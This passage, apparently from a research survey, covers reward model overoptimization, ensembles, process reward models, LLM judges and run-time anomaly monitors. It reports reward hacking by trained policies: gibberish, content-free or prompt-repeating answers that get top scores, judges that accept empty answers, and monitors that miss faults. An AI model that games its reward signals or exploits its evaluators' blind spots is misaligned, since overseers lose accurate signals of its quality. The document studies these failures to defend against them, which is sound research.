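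Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered its final gold score.

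The researchers also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, the variance between members almost tripled when the policy maximized the mean. With noisy labels, the variance started much higher. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Maximizing the mean evidently moved the policy toward answers the members disagreed about, and a penalty can discourage this.

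Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The gains also held for larger proxy reward models and for different amounts of training data, so ensembles can add to the benefits of larger models and more data.

### Members with separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each language model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They built some five-member ensembles from reward models that shared a pretrained model, and others from reward models that each had a different one.

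The tasks were to summarize online posts, to continue a conversation helpfully, and to write news summaries consistent with the article. Human raters provided the comparisons for the first two.

The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On post summaries, the 25 largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimization revealed their differences. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other reward models from the same pretrained model, and 76% as large when scored by those from different pretrained models. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared some errors that the others did not.

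Ensembles with separate pretraining also chose better summaries. The researchers used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the original policy's. With best-of-64, the win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for the mean of an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for the mean of one with separate pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered less. With separate pretraining, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%.

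The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table shows the judge's average score on the conversation task after training against one of the smallest reward models or against the mean of five of them.

| Weight λ of the KL penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
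| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Answers got worse in all three cases with the weakest penalty, but much less when the reward models were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, the scores at this penalty were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55, so a better reward model removed most of the problem the ensemble was meant to solve.

The judge had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on these comparisons, as a second judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' answers to those from single models, but it found more reward hacking than the original judge.

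### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the answers that ensembles did not prevent. On the conversation task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for three of the ensemble's five members and for the ensemble itself. Summaries of posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors less likely but the summaries less informative. Ensembles brought only small improvements on this task, and separate pretraining made little difference.

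Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying in the training data, and optimization amplified both preferences. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. Several reward models with separate pretraining still learned to score them higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues offer a general explanation for these shared errors. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, where small differences between models change whether a case is rated good or bad. But far from the training data, all the models may extrapolate in the same direction.

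### Cheaper ensembles

Training and storing five separately pretrained language models, or five fully fine-tuned copies of one large model, takes a lot of computing resources. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) takes far fewer. It freezes the pretrained weights W and learns a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so an ensemble needs only one copy of W and a separate pair of matrices for each member.

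Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of ordinary LoRA ensembles were too similar. As the researchers optimized a policy, the members' disagreement rose quickly up to a KL of about 50 nats. Between 50 and 100 nats, the disagreement hardly distinguished good answers from those of overoptimized policies.

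One remedy stacks the members' A matrices. If the members are identical, the stack has no more independent rows than a single matrix. An extra term in the loss rewards a larger *nuclear norm* (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours more independent rows. With this term, disagreement rose gradually throughout optimization. On standard tests, the term made almost no difference for summaries, where both ensembles had 69.7% accuracy, with calibration errors of 0.480 and 0.481. It helped slightly on a question-answering task with larger reward models, where accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.0% and calibration error fell from 0.496 to 0.485.

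Policies trained on the mean of the diverse ensemble still overoptimized substantially, as measured by a gold model with 6 billion parameters. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the mean eliminated this overoptimization in four runs. The method also beat a single fully fine-tuned reward model on the question-answering task, while training only 1.25% of the parameters. But the gold model for that task was smaller than the reward models it was used to check (3 billion parameters versus 7 billion), though it was trained on more data.

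As with EDAC's Q-networks, the extra term itself creates part of this disagreement. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may discourage good answers that are only slightly unfamiliar.

Barla and colleagues apply the minimum rule to policies instead of reward models. They divide the comparisons into separate parts and train one LoRA policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. Apart from a correction for each prompt, an answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it. To generate an answer, they draw one from a single policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability divided by that policy's own. If the lowest probabilities of all possible answers add up to 0.5, this takes two draws on average, and if they add up to 0.01, it takes 100. Generation is therefore slow when the policies disagree. They also describe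 a faster approximation that works token by token.

Training each ensemble member on separate data should make the members' random errors more independent, but it gives each member less to learn from, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data. Even with separate data, the policies start from the same language model. Barla and colleagues' guarantee covers only the case where a table can list every prompt and answer.

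### Why the results differ

Gleave and Irving's weak correlation between disagreement and error is compatible with Coste and colleagues' large gains. The correlation covers all errors on existing summaries, including those too small to affect a choice. A penalty on disagreement only has to lower the scores of the few answers that optimization would otherwise select, and Coste and colleagues found that disagreement grew as the policy moved toward such answers.

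The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the results of Coste and colleagues and those of Eisenstein and colleagues. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a gold model labelled the comparisons and the added label noise was random, so the noise did not consistently favour any feature of an answer. Human raters can have consistent preferences, such as for longer summaries, and every reward model learns these preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute their more negative conclusion to the use of real data.

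The amount of optimization also differed. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 for best-of-12,500. This may be why the mean did as well as the cautious rules in one set of experiments and led to overoptimization in the other.

### The part of the error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the problem mathematically. In a simple version, each member's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. All the parts are independent of one another, and the individual parts have equal variances. For N members,

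variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/N

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (N − 1)/N

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that is individual to each member (u), not the part that all members share (c), and disagreement measures only the individual part. Suppose five members have independent errors, with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1. The error of their mean then has a variance of 0.2, and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If instead Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the variance is 1.02 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. Disagreement is a tenth as large in the second case, although the variance of the error is about five times as large.

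More members help less than one might expect. If the members' errors have equal variances and an average correlation of ρ, N members reduce the error as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

When the members' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces error variance as much as averaging 1.67 independent ones. Averaging a hundred is equivalent to averaging 1.98 independent members, and no ensemble size is equivalent to more than two.

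No statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal an error that all the members share. If all five members give an answer a 3, it may be worth 3, or it may be worth 0 with a shared error of 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, the policy optimized against the ensemble converges to the one that is best according to the biased average.

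Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how much a search can exploit the ensemble's errors. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, and the ensemble picks the answer it scores highest out of n, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v × ln n), apart from any constant that the members add to every answer. The loss in true quality, compared with the truly best of the n answers, is at most twice that. By this bound, an ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent members can search 181 answers (32 to the power of 1.5) with the same risk as one member searching 32. Four independent members could search about a million. The bound does not apply to the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied.

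Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for a real ensemble of four reward models from three model families. With best-of-32 on 200 prompts, the ensemble overstated the chosen answer's quality by 33% less than a single member did for one language model's answers, and by 46% less for another's. The loss in quality fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively.

These measurements used another reward model as the standard of quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in such a standard look exactly like errors that all the members share, so the true effective number may be higher than 1.5. The choice of standard also matters a great deal, since the scores of two possible standards had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The same problem could affect experiments that rely on a single gold model.

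A further test avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five reward models solved 12 problems. The minimum, the variance penalty and a rule that weights members by their error correlations each solved 13, and the best single model, chosen on separate data, solved nine. None of these differences is statistically reliable. The five-member mean solved 2.8 percentage points more problems than the single models did on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The language model got only 3% of its answers right, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

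Outside evidence could in principle set a limit on the error for a particular task. Afrin and Shihab derive such a limit from pairs of answers with known quality, but with 80 pairs it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000. Disagreement between the models can still reveal some failures, since two models on the same scale can't both be right if they rate an answer very differently.

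### Cautious training before optimization

Developers may also try to limit reward hacking by starting from a cautious policy. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general chat comparisons with DPO, using KL weights λ of 0.31, 1 and 2.38. A higher λ should keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version on mathematics problems to maximize the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models.

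The researchers divided the reward score and the true accuracy each by its starting value, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. They measured damage by summing this gap over the training run, counting only positive values. The damage was 31.1 for the lowest λ, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that cautious training makes a policy's answers less varied and pushes them into regions where the reward models disagree, which further training then exploits. Disagreement did rise with λ, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the policies' entropy, which measures how varied their output is, was almost the same in all three cases, and the most cautious policy's answers were the closest to the reward models' training data. The mathematical argument is also inconsistent, because they state that entropy falls as λ rises but derive the opposite.

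The main result is also weak evidence, because three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the reward score relative to their starting values. With the lowest λ, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the researchers divided by a starting accuracy close to zero.

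The second stage of training also used a KL penalty proportional to λ, so the three versions differed in both stages. A fairer test would use the same second-stage penalty for every version, try more values of λ and repeat each run several times. This test is worth running because Sims and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues have shown that some forms of pessimism fail or even raise the values they were meant to lower.

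## Bad answers and reasoning steps that receive high scores

During training, developers can penalize answers that reward models score differently. They can also use this disagreement to search for answers that one model scores too highly, before a chatbot in training learns to give them. Such searches have produced bad answers that score far above good ones. Researchers have found similar errors in models that score single steps of a solution and in language models used as judges.

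### Training a policy to expose a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. The reward for an answer is

target's score − λ × second model's score, if the target's score is above a threshold

target's score − C, otherwise

The threshold is the average score that the target gives the original language model's answers to the same prompt. C is large enough that an answer below the threshold always receives a lower reward than one above it.

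The researchers set λ to about 10 because a simple difference between the scores would reward the wrong answers. Suppose one answer scores 5 with the target and 1 with the second model, and another scores 0.5 and −3, where the average score is 0. With λ = 1, the first answer gets 4 and the second gets 3.5, even though both models score the first above average. With λ = 10, the first gets −5 and the second gets 30.5.

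The targets were three reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, all among the best performers on RewardBench, a standard test. The attacking policy had only 8 billion. An attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's answer higher than an ordinary one but an outside judge rated the ordinary one better. Four people judged about 50 answers per method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged answers to 128 prompts, and their verdicts counted only if they stayed the same when the two answers were shown in reverse order.

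| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B | Ordinary overoptimization, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The last column shows a policy trained only to maximize the target's score, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. Its answers often had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The attacking policy found a different weakness in each target. The smallest target gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation.

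An answer can lose a comparison without being very bad, so the researchers also ran a stricter test with a gold model. To succeed, an attack had to score above average with the target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the gold model. When the researchers took the most promising of four attempts per prompt, the policy succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while ordinary overoptimization succeeded on about 1%.

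The same set-up shows when disagreement indicates a bad answer. The correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacking policy's answers. Large disagreements may therefore be informative even if small ones are mostly noise. But the policy had learned to write answers that the second model rates poorly, so a large disagreement in this sample nearly always meant that the target model was wrong. When two models disagree about an ordinary answer, a developer doesn't know which one is wrong.

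### Retraining on the answers found

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacks as training data for reward models with 8 billion parameters. They paired each of about 1,000 bad answers with an ordinary answer that scored above average, marked the ordinary one as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch on these pairs and the original comparisons. The new pairs needed no human labels. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

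Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary reward models. In the gold-model experiments, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which suggests that such benchmarks hardly measure this kind of robustness. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 bad answers made the resulting policies worse.

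New adversaries beat KataGo after similar retraining, so the failure of this attack after two rounds may only mean that this search stopped working. The search also finds a bad answer only if a second model rates it poorly. If both models overrate an answer, the policy isn't rewarded for writing it, and the developers never learn of the error.

A search doesn't need the second model if its results are obviously bad. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using only the target reward model's scores, and scrambled the policy's output so that the search could move beyond ordinary language. Their main target, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and gave gibberish from the more successful of two versions of the method an average of 43.8. All 800 gibberish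 answers from that version scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

Random strings received an average score of −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the reward model rates most gibberish correctly, and finding the exceptions takes a search. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, so a chatbot in normal training would probably not drift this far. A simple fluency check would probably also catch the high-scoring gibberish, but it would miss an answer that repeats the prompt.

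### Scores for unfinished solutions

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores a solution after each step. Developers use PRMs to decide which partial solutions a language model should continue, and as a reward in training. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes a common type of PRM that predicts the success rate of a partial solution. For each partial solution in the training data, a language model writes N continuations, and the label is the share K/N that reach the correct answer. Such a PRM estimates V(s), where the state s is the problem with the steps so far, the policy is the language model that writes the continuations, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer.

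Other PRMs predict whether each step is correct, which can be very different from the chance of success. The first step in a very hard problem may deserve a high score for correctness but leave only a small chance of success. When a language model makes a mistake and later corrects it, the mistaken step can receive a high label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats as noise. The label is noise for a PRM that should find mistakes, but it is accurate for a value function because the language model does tend to succeed from that step.

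Process reward models (PRMs), which are meant to find mistakes in reasoning, also often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). One cause is that the training data contain more "correct" labels than "incorrect" ones, because even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) addresses this kind of error with a second network that turns correct steps into wrong ones, which the PRM then learns to recognize.

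### Predicted and measured chances of success

Suppose a process reward model (PRM) rates a step 0.9, and 3 of 10 continuations from that step reach the correct answer. The measured success rate is 0.3, so the score seems 0.6 too high. Ten continuations are a small sample, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. But if it were 0.9, three or fewer successes would occur in only about one in 110,000 sets of ten, so the score is almost certainly an overestimate.

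Suppose 40% of the steps in a set have scores near 0.9, but only 30% of the continuations from those steps succeed. If the other scores are accurate, the expected calibration error is about 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.24.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues made this comparison for six language models in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). Each model wrote eight solutions per problem and eight continuations of every partial solution. The problems came from MATH500, which resembles the PRM's training data, and from the much harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. The table shows the expected calibration error of a leading open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after the researchers corrected the PRM.

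| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama, 8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen, 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the error was overestimation. On AIME, scores that were too high accounted for at least 96% of the squared error for every language model. Park and colleagues report that overestimation is worse for weaker language models, and the MATH500 results show the same pattern. The PRM's input doesn't specify which language model will continue the solution, so the PRM can't lower its estimate for a weak one. On AIME, however, the error was largest for R1-Qwen, which solved the most problems (14% at the first attempt).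 Perhaps its wrong solutions looked more convincing than those of Llama 1B, which solved 0.4%.

Part of the gap may come from treating the score as an estimate of the chance of success when it was not meant to be one. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, describe the Qwen PRM as a model that locates the first error, so its score for a step can be correct and still be far above the chance of success. But Park and colleagues also found overestimates with Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained entirely on sampled success rates.

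Their correction replaces the PRM's single output with three, which estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% *quantiles* of the success rate. The true rate should fall below the 10% quantile in only one case in ten. If p is the measured success rate and r the prediction for quantile β, the loss is

loss = β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. Implicit Q-learning's asymmetric loss instead penalizes low predictions more heavily. The researchers trained the new outputs on 500 problems from the MATH training set.

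Simpler corrections adjust all scores with a single curve, for example by lowering every 0.9 to 0.6. They worked for some weak language models but generally failed on AIME, because a score of 0.9 corresponds to a different chance of success on an easy problem than on a hard one. Quantile regression can adjust scores differently for different problems. Its near-perfect calibration for Llama 1B on AIME is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 1B hardly ever succeeds there, so a PRM that always predicted 0 would also be almost perfectly calibrated.

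Good calibration also doesn't mean a PRM can pick the best solution. The PRM ReasonEval was fairly well calibrated before any correction. But when it chose among 64 of R1-Qwen's solutions to each MATH500 problem, only 63% of its choices were correct, compared with 76% for a single attempt. The poorly calibrated Qwen PRM chose correctly 86% of the time.

### Letting the score decide how often to try

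If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of independent attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

To reach a success probability of C = 0.99, a step with an estimated 0.9 chance of success per attempt needs two attempts. If the true chance is 0.3, the step needs 13 attempts, and two will produce a success only 51% of the time. An overestimate therefore makes the language model stop before it has made enough attempts.

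Park and colleagues used this formula to set the number of attempts per problem, from 1 to 64, based on the PRM's score before the language model had written anything. With the original scores, the formula gave an average of 1.04 attempts on MATH500. One attempt is enough only if p is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have predicted almost certain success on nearly every problem. Llama 1B then solved 23% of the problems, no more than with a single attempt, while it solved 48% with a fixed 64 attempts.

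With the corrected 10% quantile, Llama 1B averaged 41 attempts and solved 46% of problems. Qwen2.5 7B solved 84% with 15 attempts, compared with 85% with 64. On AIME, the corrected estimates led to over 90% of the maximum number of attempts, so they saved little computation. Making that many attempts is reasonable for problems the models rarely solve, though a system could also respond to such a low estimate by reporting that it has no reliable answer.

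Newer PRMs are trained to estimate how reliable their own scores are. A label of 0.3 is much less certain if it comes from 3 successes in 10 than from 30 in 100. The model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) learns from the counts and predicts a distribution with mean μ and concentration κ. With μ = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.14 for κ = 10 and 0.05 for κ = 100. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) extends the quantile approach so that users can request any quantile, not just those fixed in training.

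### Training a policy on step scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, using only the scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the reward. With a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one introductory sentence with no mathematics in it, which scored well because this PRM checks for errors and the sentence contained none.

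To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy's solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy had averaged 0.25, so style alone accounted for 43% of the gain from training. For solutions that no policy had optimized, rewording usually changed the score by less than 0.1, so a test on ordinary solutions would have missed this weakness.

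Neither PRM relied much on the question. Removing it lowered scores by an average of 0.07 for the Qwen PRM and 0.20 for a larger Skywork PRM. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen PRM's scores by an average of 0.78, but lowered the Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.15.

The policy in the training experiment could solve hardly any AIME problems before training. The result shows that PRM scores can rise without any improvement in reasoning, but a policy that often succeeded might have learned something useful before starting to exploit the scores.

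### Judges that accept answers with no content

Many developers use a language model as a judge, which reads an answer and gives a verdict in words. When the training questions have known solutions, the judge typically receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. This should be easier than judging quality without a reference.

When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that the judge kept accepting the policy's answers even though they had shrunk to under 30 tokens and contained no reasoning. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested ten answers on five sets of questions. None of the answers had any content, so every acceptance was an error.

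| Judge | Accepted on average | Highest rate for one answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with content-free examples added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges are reliable on ordinary answers. Qwen2.5 72B's verdicts had a kappa of 0.88 with human verdicts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their errors, like KataGo's errors on rings, occur on inputs that ordinary tests don't contain.

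For the retrained judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test answers was among the added examples. The new judge agreed with people about as well as before (a kappa of 0.90). The table shows that ordinary training as a judge had already removed most of the problem, and the extra examples removed most of what was left.

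Among Qwen2.5 judges, error rates were low at 7 and 14 billion parameters and higher at 32 and 72 billion. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended questions.

Other training runs have failed in the same way. In one run from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the judge rewarded 216 wrong answers, 200 of which were empty. Retraining the judge reduced false rewards by 94% on average over ten runs.

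The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reject empty answers more reliably. Mistaking a failed task for a completed one is a related error that is harder to fix. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could distinguish AI agents that had completed a task from agents that had wrongly reported success. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence of success, whether or not the agent had made the required changes.

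### Whether a judge's confidence reveals its errors

*Jagged Judges* (2026) describes three ways to measure a judge's confidence: ask it for a number, repeat the question and count the verdicts, or read the probability the model assigns to the verdict's first word.

Stated confidence is usually too high. In a related task from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to choose the legal rule that fits a case or decline to choose. When no option was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Rejecting every choice with a confidence below 0.90 greatly reduced these errors, so stated confidence was somewhat informative. But finding a suitable threshold requires labelled examples.

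Asking a judge the same question several times helps only if the judge is usually right. If a judge accepts an empty answer 30% of the time, a majority vote of five accepts it 16% of the time. If the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the vote accepts it 99% of the time, and the near-unanimous verdicts look like high confidence. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason in writing and then took a majority vote of five. The average false acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5 7B.

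The probability of the verdict's first word is uninformative if the judge writes out its reasoning first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the written reasoning already contains the decision, and the verdict just copies it.

*Probes*, small learned error predictors that read a model's internal activations, are more promising. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) covers 64 open-weight judges. On pairs of answers designed to mislead, probes agreed with people clearly more often than the judges' own verdicts did, but this advantage largely disappeared on tasks where judges scored answers against a list of criteria. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes on activations from before the verdict to predict whether swapping the order of the two answers would change the verdict. The probes worked for all four judges tested and on a second benchmark without further training.

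*Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that if reviewers could check only 5% of answers, using a probe to choose them would catch 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than using the model's stated judgement of its own answers. But the probe's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27 when the questions, the numerical precision and the permitted answer length all changed.

Probes also need access to the judge's activations, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) warns that they may need retraining whenever the judge changes. *HARVE* (2026) uses pairs of answers that a reward model has already scored wrongly to find the directions in its activations associated with these errors. Like the search for KataGo's ring channels, this requires knowing the weakness in advance. A policy that searches for high scores may find errors unlike any in the probe's training data.

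## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while an agent runs

A run-time monitor can learn from records of normal operation alone, unlike a probe, which learns from examples of past errors. While a trained agent runs, the monitor scores how unusual each step looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm can trigger a switch to a safer policy, such as one that parks a self-driving car at the roadside. In simulations, the best monitors detect many kinds of fault. But detecting a change in conditions doesn't show whether the agent's value estimates are wrong, because they may stay accurate after a large change or become badly wrong after a small one.

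### Eight detectors for a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing. A DQN agent reads eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. The agent had already learned to land reliably and did not change during the test. Each detector learned from 30 normal episodes. The researchers recorded 20 episodes for each of nine faults. Each fault began a third of the way through a 500-step episode.

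The best detector on average was the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023. Several networks each predict a distribution of possible next states from the current state and action. PEDM draws samples from these distributions, and its score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the nearest sample. Suppose the craft's sampled heights are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.3. The score is 0.01 if the actual height is 10, but 2.56 if a weak engine leaves the craft at 8.

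The second-best detector, *time-series features*, summarizes the last few readings with statistics such as their mean and spread, then measures how far these are from normal. It can detect a flickering sensor even if each reading is plausible on its own.

*Ensemble disagreement* here measures how much several networks' predictions of the next state differ from one another, not whether they match what actually happens. If an engine loses half its power, the disagreement may rise only once the craft drifts into states unlike those in the networks' training data.

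The *Mahalanobis distance* is a density score that measures how far a state is from the average normal state, adjusting for how much the readings usually vary and how they vary together. The other four detectors were a more flexible density estimate, a reconstruction score, a running total of deviations (CUSUM), and a measure of how quickly similar trajectories move apart (Lyapunov divergence).

### Comparing scores at the same time step

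Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault begins can overstate how well it detects the fault, because scores can also rise during a normal episode. For example, landing may be harder to predict than falling. A detector that only counted steps would score every step after the fault higher than every step before it, giving it a perfect AUROC of 1.

Mittag and colleagues compared each step after a fault began with the same step of a normal episode that started from the same random seed. A detector that only counts steps would score 0.5 on this test, which is chance level. Lyapunov divergence's score fell from 0.901 to 0.539. It had scored 0.812 when the researchers marked the later part of normal episodes as faulty, though nothing had gone wrong in them. PEDM's score fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

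The table shows averages over the nine faults. The third column gives the share of normal steps that a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The last column gives the number of steps between the fault's onset and the first alarm at the detector's actual threshold, or 334 if no alarm came before the end.

| Detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged | Steps to first alarm |
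|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Flexible density estimate | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction score | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

### Easy faults and hard ones

Time-series features detected three faults almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998: random noise in the readings, readings that dropped to zero, and readings shuffled in time. The flexible density estimate did best when all readings suddenly shifted (0.997) and when an engine command got stuck (0.919). PEDM did best on the other four faults, but its scores varied widely.

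PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when every movement of the craft became 2.2 times as large, but 0.608 when movements became only 15% larger. When the movements grew gradually over 200 steps, it was 0.869.

The best result for delayed observations was only 0.697. A delayed reading is a normal state the craft was in a few steps earlier, and the next delayed reading is usually the state that followed it. The only inconsistency is that the recorded action belongs to a later moment, and a detector that uses only states can't register that.

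The hardest fault to detect changed the craft's movements only on steps when the agent chose the main engine. PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors, at 0.636. It takes the action as an input, so it should be better suited to this fault than the others. Most detectors performed near chance or far worse than they did elsewhere.

### Late alarms and false alarms

PEDM ranked faulty steps above normal ones better than any other detector, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score among the normal steps held back for calibration, so a faulty step could easily score higher than the matching normal step and still stay below it. For the fault tied to the main engine, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes. When all movements became larger, PEDM took 297 steps, while the detector using time-series features took 27 with a slightly lower AUROC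 (0.899).

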